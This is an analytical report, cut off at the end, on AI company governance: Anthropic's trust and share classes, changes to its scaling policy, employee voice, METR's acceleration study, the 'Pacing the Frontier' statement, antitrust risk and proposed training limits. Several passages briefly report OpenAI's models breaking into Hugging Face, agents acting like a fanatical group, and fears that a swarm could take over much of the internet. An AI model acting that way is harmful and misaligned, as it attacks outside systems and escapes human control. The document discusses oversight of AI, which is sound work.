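Anthropic's trustees are respected people, but few of them know much about AI safety. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four who held seats in October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health charity, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke used to head the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, was one of the original trustees. He left in 2024 to work for the US government and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees don't need to judge a safety test themselves if they can recognise a director who can, but they would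 find it hard to notice that a director had misjudged one.

### What the founders, investors and employees hold

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It divided its stock into five classes for the sale.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Financial stake |
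|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T | The trust | Most seats on the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

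The founders' voting power far exceeds their financial stake. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company. Together, the seven founders own about 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. That would leave them with about 2% of the company, but their single Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the general vote.

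The founders vote the Class F share as a group. If there is no majority among them, the share follows the public vote. With seven founders and a yes-or-no question, this can happen only if somebody abstains. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If only three founders remain, two of them could in principle outvote every other shareholder on general matters.

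Neither the founders nor the trust can appoint the whole board alone. The founders' vote normally decides the seats that the trust does not fill. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust has no say over daily management or strategy. The trust's control of most board seats makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

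The trust's independence also depends on how easily others can abolish it. When Anthropic introduced the trust, it said that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In June, Fortune (2026) described a law paper that identified this as the main weakness in the design but still preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's. Because the company's certificate of incorporation contains no way to override the trust, loops inferred that the rule must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. If the required majority is 60%, the trustees have to worry about annoying investors, but if it is 95%, they would be almost impossible to remove.

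Amazon and Google look less likely to supply most of such a majority than critics used to fear, because they now hold mainly non-voting shares. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic's staff, unlike employees at Google and OpenAI, have a formal say in the most important decision about who controls the company.

The same kind of alliance defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign, but Anthropic's could achieve something similar by voting. A vote would be orderly, but this possibility weakens the trust in the situation it exists for, when the founders and most employees want to go ahead and the trustees think it too dangerous. Staff who share the trustees' worry could protect the trust by refusing to vote with the founders.

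### From a test result to a release

Anthropic first published its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company lists version 3.3 as taking effect on 26 May 2026.

The policy gives a central role to the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who makes sure the company follows it. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, took over this post in 2024. He is harder to push aside than an ordinary safety manager because he has a vote in the founders' group. But he also has billions of dollars in Anthropic shares, and much of the work he has to check is done by his own colleagues.

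The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set out how the company decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether to deploy it. The staff who tested the model wrote a report on its capabilities, and other staff could comment on the report. Amodei and the officer then made both decisions together. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and the trust, but they didn't need approval from either. The company also promised that if a model needed safeguards that weren't ready, it would act promptly to reduce the risk until they were.

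| Who | Role in the 2025 policy | Formal check |
|---|---|---|
| Testing staff | Write the reports | The officer and the chief executive can disagree |
| Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | Decide on thresholds and deployment | The board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive |
| Board | Receives the decision, and approves changes to the policy | The trust can replace most directors |
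| Trust | Receives the decision, and advises on changes to the policy | Supermajorities can change its powers |

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a particular release, whereas Anthropic's trustees would have to act through directors. They could replace a director who ignored a danger, but that may take weeks and a release decision can take days, so they are better placed to influence later releases than the current one. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan has long experience of deciding whether products are safe enough to sell in a heavily regulated industry, but neither man is an AI researcher.

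Amodei and the officer can propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that the company no longer had to protect a model's weights against sophisticated insiders. About a week later it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Because Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it took effect, the standard did not constrain the company much, though the change may have been sensible, since defending against one's own engineers is very hard.

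In February 2026 the company rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic (2026) said the new version would keep what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. The new version also dropped the commitment to stop training if safeguards fell behind, regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic now distinguishes what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It told investors much the same later that year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if its rivals do too.

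Stopping alone would be expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter and had committed to spend $895.4 billion on compute, which is about 13 years of revenue at that rate. The company expects to grow a great deal, so the commitments are less alarming than they look, but a long pause would make them very hard to pay. Anyone inside Anthropic who argues for a long pause is now also arguing that the company should risk failing to meet its contracts.

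### How employees can object

Employees who think Anthropic has broken its policy can report this anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In the 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to let them take complaints about the officer to the board. It also promised that no contract would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. California law has since added protection for employees who assess severe AI risks and report a danger to the authorities.

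These channels are for reporting breaches of the rules. An employee who thinks a rule is too weak has no breach to report, and if the company loosens a rule, conduct that used to be a breach is allowed. The channels therefore help enforce the existing policy, but the leadership still controls the policy's content.

Anthropic has published a few of its own lapses. In October 2024 it said that it had finished one set of tests three days late, and that this and similar problems had posed little risk. The admission suggests that somebody was checking, though it doesn't show what would happen to an employee who reported something embarrassing a week before a major launch.

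Anthropic's handling of severance agreements is better evidence that complaints can work. In July 2024, after a public discussion of these agreements, the co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some departing employees had signed promises not to disparage the company. He said Anthropic was removing these terms and would not use them to silence safety concerns. But the change was easy to make, and OpenAI had just faced a scandal over much harsher terms.

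On larger questions, the public record mostly shows leaders explaining decisions to staff. In July 2025 Wired published an internal message in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf states. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He answered employees' objections at length, but went ahead with the plan. In 2026 Anthropic's leaders refused the Pentagon's terms at considerable cost. Many employees evidently approved, but it's not clear that they influenced the decision.

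Employees may have the most influence where leaders depend on them for facts. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help judge how much AI was speeding up research. Each respondent supplied a small part of the evidence for a decision that was Amodei and Kaplan's to make. People later disagreed about whether the company could learn much from such a survey.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

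Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare for dangerous models. If a safeguard takes six months to build, models normally improve by six months' worth of progress in the meantime, but they improve by a year's worth if progress doubles in speed. The company then has to start work when dangerous models still look a year away at the usual speed.

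The 2025 policy defined dramatic acceleration numerically, using "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in how efficiently the training uses it. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the leading model had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It would treat progress as dramatically faster if it observed or projected two years of such growth in one year, or roughly a thousandfold (35 × 35). The threshold in the current policy also applies whether Anthropic has already seen the acceleration or only expects it.

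The outside evaluation organisation METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on this risk and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. It thought the staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. It also objected that the report overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI could do researchers' whole jobs. METR had good reason to distrust such surveys, because in a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools but thought the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI tools are far better now, but people may still misjudge how much time the tools save them.

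A person's impression of writing code faster may also be a poor guide to how much research as a whole has sped up. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, published his own estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, and some of his colleagues disagreed with it. A reader commenting on the estimate explained part of the difficulty. If researchers spend half their time writing code and AI makes this ten times faster, the same work takes 55% of the time, so they get through 1.8 times as much. Even if writing code took no time, they could only double their output unless the other half of the work also sped up.

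METR then obtained access to Anthropic's internal data for a study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which it published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

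Five days later, Anthropic told investors in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It said it based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current models.

Anthropic and its evaluator, METR, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research enough to matter, but METR made a stronger claim about what had already happened. They differed partly because they used different measures. METR measured performance on tasks and compared recent progress with 2024 and 2025, which were already fast years. Anthropic's 2025 definition used effective compute and an earlier comparison period. A doubling on METR's measure therefore doesn't prove that the acceleration Anthropic had defined had already occurred.

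The company's wording was also convenient. If Anthropic had said that current models met the threshold, people would have asked when they first did and why the August report had missed it. A judgement about future models raises neither question. Still, acting on a forecast is the more cautious way to use a threshold, because a company that waits to measure the acceleration will start preparing late. Anthropic deserves some credit for writing a rule that allowed this and applying it.

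Nothing public shows who inside the company pressed for the announcement. The deciding factor may have been METR's findings, which Anthropic must have seen before publication because it redacted them. It may also have been advice from the company's lawyers, since investors can sue over a misleading S-1. Employees who had seen the internal data may have argued for the announcement too. A dated record of what the officer recommended would help distinguish between these explanations.

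Outsiders cannot fully check METR's assessment either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable if the evidence describes how to accelerate AI research, but the redactions leave the public relying on the judgement of METR, which itself depends on Anthropic for access. Anthropic's February report had also relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

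### Leaving OpenAI and leaving Anthropic

Anthropic's founders started the company because they had given up on changing OpenAI from within. Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's vice-president of research and had helped to lead the work on GPT-3, left at the end of 2020, at about the same time as his sister and several close colleagues. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to take some people you trust and pursue your own.

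This exit was unusually powerful because the group could raise money and take its skills with it. OpenAI also lost some of the people most likely to object, as one would expect from Hirschman's theory. When its board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, several researchers who might have supported the directors had been working for a competitor for nearly three years. The board briefly tried to merge with Anthropic, which would in effect have brought those researchers back.

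Anthropic made it easier for others to leave OpenAI. Jan Leike joined in 2024 after his team had struggled to get chips, and Andrea Vallone followed in 2026. Safety researchers can complain more freely when they have somewhere else to work. But the founders' exit also gave OpenAI a strong competitor, and both companies now give competition as the reason for not slowing down alone. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in 2022 and held it back until after ChatGPT had appeared. It has shown much less restraint since, though it would have far less influence if it had stayed small.

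People have also left Anthropic with misgivings. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in a public letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organisation. He did not accuse Anthropic of any specific breach.

Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and gave testimony, combining what Hirschman calls exit and voice. Testimony can bring what an employee knows to people with power over the company. A former employee no longer risks losing the job, but their information will go out of date rather soon if the company's research is speeding up.

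### Does joining buy influence or lend credibility?

There are arguments for joining a company like Anthropic besides the hope of winning debates inside it. Remmelt Ellen's critics had argued that if a worried person refuses the job, someone less worried will take it. Some research can be done properly only on the strongest models, which the companies keep to themselves, and an employee may see a dangerous result months before any outsider. Supporters add that a careful company can set an example for its competitors. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its own the following spring. The British government was also asking companies for such policies at the time, so Anthropic does not deserve all the credit.

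Opponents reply that a company gains more from its safety staff than it gives them. They argue that safety staff reassure customers, recruits and legislators, and that their research makes products more reliable and easier to sell. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Many people who take safety jobs at Anthropic consider that plan the most dangerous one an AI company could pursue, yet an employee who joined to slow such work may spend most of her time making it possible. Mowshowitz also thinks the company played down the danger in what it told investors.

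Whether the public benefits when a talented researcher joins a company depends on how much she improves its reviews and how much her reputation leads the regulator to relax. Suppose the company's reviewers miss 20 of every 100 dangerous releases and the regulator catches half of those, so 10 reach the public. After she joins, the reviewers miss only 18, and 9 reach the public if the regulator works as hard as before. But if the regulator relaxes a little because of her reputation and catches only 40% of the 18, almost 11 reach the public, which is worse than if she had not joined. If there is no regulator, her work reduces the number from 20 to 18 and her reputation does no harm.

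An unknown graduate is unlikely to change how a regulator behaves, so for her the ordinary effects of the job probably matter more. A famous scientist or a former central banker lends a company much more credibility, and should want more formal power in return. The same goes for a large group. If hundreds of safety researchers join the same company, legislators may conclude that the problem is being handled well, though no single researcher could have given them that impression. Ellen's argument for a public boycott addressed this collective effect.

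The example also suggests that the case for working inside an AI company gets weaker as outside oversight gets stronger, unless insiders help strengthen that oversight by giving evaluators such as METR good data and by publishing unwelcome results. A researcher whose employer lets her do neither mainly improves the employer's reputation.

Neither side can point to many decisions that ordinary safety employees at Anthropic clearly changed. This is weaker evidence against their influence than it seems, because a concern that leads a team to fix a model before launch is not visible to the public. Someone considering a job there should therefore ask for specific examples, such as when a safety researcher last delayed a release and who overruled whom.

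Many Anthropic employees hold shares in the company, whose expected value KSL put at $1.5 trillion. The shares give them a financial incentive to believe that their employer is the responsible AI company, and those who plan to give most of their wealth to good causes may find it even easier to believe. The founders' pledges to donate would alone be worth about $100 billion at the middle of the price range in the S-1. If some of that money goes to organisations that scrutinise AI companies, people outside Anthropic may also become reluctant to criticise it. But once employees can sell their shares, they can afford to resign.

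## The Pacing the Frontier statement: employees of rival companies act together

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they can't slow down alone because their competitors would overtake them. Employees of a single company can do little about that. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of rival AI companies issued a joint public statement about the problem. They addressed it to the US government, not to their employers.

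### What the signatories asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI systems might then improve faster than people can understand or control them. It says the world might need more time to deal with the risks, but each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow all of them together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

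One such tool might be a way to check how much compute a foreign company is using for a training run. Another might be an agreement on which test results should trigger a slowdown. The signatories did not name any tools or say who would order a slowdown and who would enforce it.

The signatories also did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a slowdown, not a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no company paused. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), this was because none of them could be confident that the others would follow.

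### Who signed

The statement had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The count had risen to 1,171 by 29 July, and the software developer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 by 2 August. The organisers checked each signatory through a work email address or proof of employment, for which they suggested a photograph of a staff badge, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026).

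Late on 28 July the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list. It showed 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz passed on a slightly later estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are rough, because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn and some of Google's signatories worked outside DeepMind. Huxiu put Anthropic's share at about a quarter, presumably because it assumed a much smaller workforce.

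Many executives signed this statement alongside their staff, whereas Google's employees had petitioned against their executives' decisions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of his co-founders signed. So did Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who run OpenAI's research, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Other signatories included Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, who leads Google DeepMind's work on safety and alignment. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

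Anthropic employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their chief executive, which takes little courage, so their signatures are weaker evidence of independent worry than the 62 from Meta, whose chief executive took the opposite side. But most of Anthropic's staff did not sign, so the pressure to sign can't have been very strong. Across all the companies, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories hid their names from the public, and some of them probably saw a risk in signing.

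None of the signatories threatened to resign. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on managers, as the letter from OpenAI's staff did in 2023, and that this one would fail because it tried to change government policy. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, thought such letters very useful because officials know how little they understand about AI and want credible support before they act.

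### Why each company keeps racing

The signatories' problem can be written as a game in which two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. Each company's points show how good it thinks the outcome is for itself, counting both profit and safety.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets T |
| **A races** | A gets T, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

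Both companies would rather slow together than race together, but neither wants to slow alone. The right remedy depends on T, what a company gets by racing while its rival slows.

If T is 3, this is an assurance game. A company that expects its rival to slow does best by slowing too, because it gets 4 rather than 3. It races only if it fears that its rival will race. With these numbers, A should slow if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that B will. If slowing alone would be ruinous, and worth −5 rather than 1, A needs to be more than 87.5% sure. Two companies that sincerely want to slow down may therefore keep racing because they lack good information about each other. They need a reliable way to check what the other is doing, but they don't need anyone to punish them for racing.

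If T is 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is worth one point more than slowing whatever the other company does, so proof that B is slowing doesn't help. Somebody has to change the payoffs. Suppose a government fines any company that races, which lowers its payoff by 2 points. Racing is then worth 3 against a slow rival and 0 against a fast one, while slowing is worth 4 and 1. Both companies slow down and get 4 points each instead of 2, so both have reason to support the fine.

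Monitoring can sometimes replace a fine when the companies interact repeatedly. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma every month for a year, and each will go back to racing as soon as it catches the other cheating. A company that cheats from the start gains 1 point a month until its rival finds out and loses 2 points a month after that, so it comes out ahead only if the cheating stays secret for more than eight months. But near an agreed end date, few months remain in which the rival could retaliate. And if a few months' lead would let a company automate its research and stay ahead for good, retaliation would come too late.

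Axios called the companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma, but it described only the danger of slowing alone, which also exists in an assurance game. In June, Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That statement doesn't show which game the companies are in, because a company that hoped to race while the others slowed would say the same thing as one in an assurance game.

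A sincere company might also have a high T. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a responsible company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices, and more strongly when it is ahead. A company that believes this about itself may conclude that the world would be safer if it raced while the others slowed down. If several companies believe it, they are in a prisoner's dilemma even though none of them is greedy. One such company is enough to spoil an assurance game for the rest, because they can no longer expect everyone to slow down.

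### What a public list of names can do

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

The public list of names matters in the assurance game because people at both companies can read it and know that the others can read it too. If a pollster instead told companies A and B privately that the other's researchers would like to slow down, A would know that B's researchers were worried, but not whether B had heard the same about A. B might still race because it feared that A would, so A might race too. The signatures also showed employees who had worried privately how many of their competitors' staff agreed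 with them.

However, the list creates common knowledge only of what people signed, and they may have understood it differently. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, thought a reader might take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of their test environments, while some signatories meant the end of humanity. He also disliked the vagueness of "pace", a term that Jasmine Wang of OpenAI had helped to coin. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and that many people would not have signed a call for the option to stop. He is probably right about the signatures, but the ambiguity also means that one signatory may want to slow down next month while another may never want to.

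The statement did not reveal T either. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, each still has the same reason to race after everyone's worries become common knowledge. Schulman himself wanted more than a statement, and hoped the companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

### Free to sign, but asking for something binding

The signatories cooperated voluntarily. The comments beside the names are marked as personal, and Pachocki's signature did not commit OpenAI to anything. But if governments used the tools the signatories asked for, the resulting limits could bind everyone at every company, including people who had refused to sign because they thought the danger was exaggerated.

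Someone can want a binding rule without being a collectivist. In the prisoner's dilemma, each company can support a fine on itself out of pure self-interest, because it gets 4 points instead of 2. This argument is harder to apply to a company that prefers the race. Its leaders might think that a delay would cause more deaths, by making medicines arrive later, than it would prevent. A collectivist could answer that the group's aim comes first, but an individualist would need a different argument, such as that racing endangers people who never accepted the risk.

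Someone also has to decide when to use the tools. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed, thought that democratic processes, rather than individual companies, should settle the pace of progress. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year shows the danger that a government that can slow the whole industry may also be able to slow a company it dislikes. The signatories would have no more control over this than Google's staff had over the use of Gemini.

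### Endorsements and suspicions

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement the same day. OpenAI said acceleration might one day be so great that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). But two weeks earlier, Demis Hassabis, then still chief executive of Google DeepMind, had proposed an international body that could slow the industry if necessary.

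Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an article in the Wall Street Journal on the day the statement appeared. Huxiu quoted him, in translation, as objecting to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. He thought the idea itself was dangerous. Zhao, whom he had hired from OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that AI was progressing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for". Their views are not strictly contradictory, since a person can want the means to slow AI development and worry about who will control them. But Zhao's signature did not change Zuckerberg's authority to decide what Meta does.

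Other critics suspected the leading companies of wanting to fix the rules in their own favour. Huxiu quoted a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News who asked whether the companies wanted to change the rules because they were about to lose, since the Chinese open model Kimi K3 had just topped a ranking. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* had already made a similar charge about an essay by Amodei in June. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) also criticised the industry for asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself.

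The payoff table partly answers that complaint, because a company that stops alone may lose its place to a rival. Whether the charge of self-interest holds depends on which limits governments would impose. Suppose the leading model scores 100, its closest follower scores 90, and both gain 20 points a year. The leader is then six months ahead. If governments set a ceiling of 110, the leader reaches it after six months and the follower catches up six months later. If they instead halve everyone's speed to 10 points a year, the gap stays at 10 points but the leader is a year ahead. A ceiling therefore removes the leader's advantage, while a speed limit protects it. Rules that are expensive to follow would also favour rich companies over small ones. The statement was too vague to show which kind of limit its signatories wanted, so critics could reasonably ask about self-interest but had little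 evidence of it.

### Executives agree in public, and customers sue

On 12 September, a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei called for a slowdown himself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two main reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted like a fanatical group. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

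He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In terms of the payoff table, the evaluators provide the assurance, and the limits might add the penalty if a government enforced them.

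Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, all responded favourably in public the same day. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that the industry should not be allowed to police itself, and that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Amodei had indeed promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice companies' commercial advantage, as one would expect of a proposal to limit how fast AI advances rather than how far.

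Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of all such subscribers. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would reduce the value of the subscriptions. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that most of the coordination took place on 12 September but that it began to take shape with the July statement. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down for safety's sake, but they object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint".

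The July statement looks like weak evidence for the plaintiffs. Its signatories asked a government for help, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. The executives' exchange in September is closer to what the plaintiffs allege, but four people can say publicly that a slowdown would be good without agreeing on what any of them will do.

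An actual agreement would carry much more legal risk. American courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, but they usually condemn an agreement to restrict output, whatever the reason for it. Felstead had warned in June that courts might treat a joint pause this way. Safety might not be an excuse. When an association of engineers argued that competing on price would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of competition law.

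Felstead applied this to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a company whose model fails a danger test pauses work on it, and the others pause work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself under public pressure, high if the companies sign a contract to pause, and somewhere in between if they sign separate contracts with a shared auditor. Commitments, checks and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Competition law therefore pushes companies towards the loosest arrangement, which might work in an assurance game but would fail in a prisoner's dilemma. A law requiring them to pause would largely solve the problem, because companies wouldn't be conspiring by obeying it.

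Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules but did not need an exemption or a law to start work. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. But by the end of November, Amodei could cite a White House accord on superintelligence that advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

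### Two proposals for a limit

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed perplexity as a measure that companies could use to set common limits. It measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. They measure it after pre-training, before any reinforcement learning.

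OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Under the chief scientist's proposal, each company would promise not to train models below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

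In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood. The proposal is better evidence of sincerity than a signature because it required OpenAI to give something up. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman also wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had hurt its competitive position. The claim that no company will slow down alone is therefore too strong, since a company may pause for a while to deal with its own safety failures even if it would not stop competing.

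On the same day, Amodei published five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and the pacing of the whole frontier. He said Anthropic had begun to follow them voluntarily. Both companies' proposals may be sincere, but OpenAI's series of ceilings would let followers catch up, while Amodei's speed limits could preserve the lead Anthropic held when he proposed them.

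Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capabilities. The difference comes from what OpenAI did after pre-training. If companies agreed to limit only the loss, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned might be more dangerous.

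The two companies' figures also can't be compared, because each company tests its models on its own private code. A company could make its model look further from the limit by choosing code that is harder to predict. An outside evaluator could fix this by testing all the models on the same hidden text. Even then, reinforcement learning could make a model much more capable without changing its loss. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's reply discussed evaluators inside the companies, while neither of OpenAI's essays named an outside verifier.

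Pachocki and Kaplan had both signed the July statement, and their exchange is roughly what Schulman had hoped for. Thousands of their colleagues have no obvious part in that exchange. The limits would also be voluntary, since Pachocki proposed that each company adopt them individually. If one company crossed a limit, the others could respect it and fall further behind, or cross it too. The companies could not write a penalty into an agreement without risking the kind of lawsuit they already face.

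## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two months after employees of rival companies asked for a way to pace AI development, a term Wang had helped to coin. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some material may have gone to an outside safety organisation.

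After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI invited the evaluators METR and Redwood Research to examine its internal records. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers told outsiders more than OpenAI allowed, and whether that was the real reason for dismissing them.

### What each side says

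The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published their account on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time".

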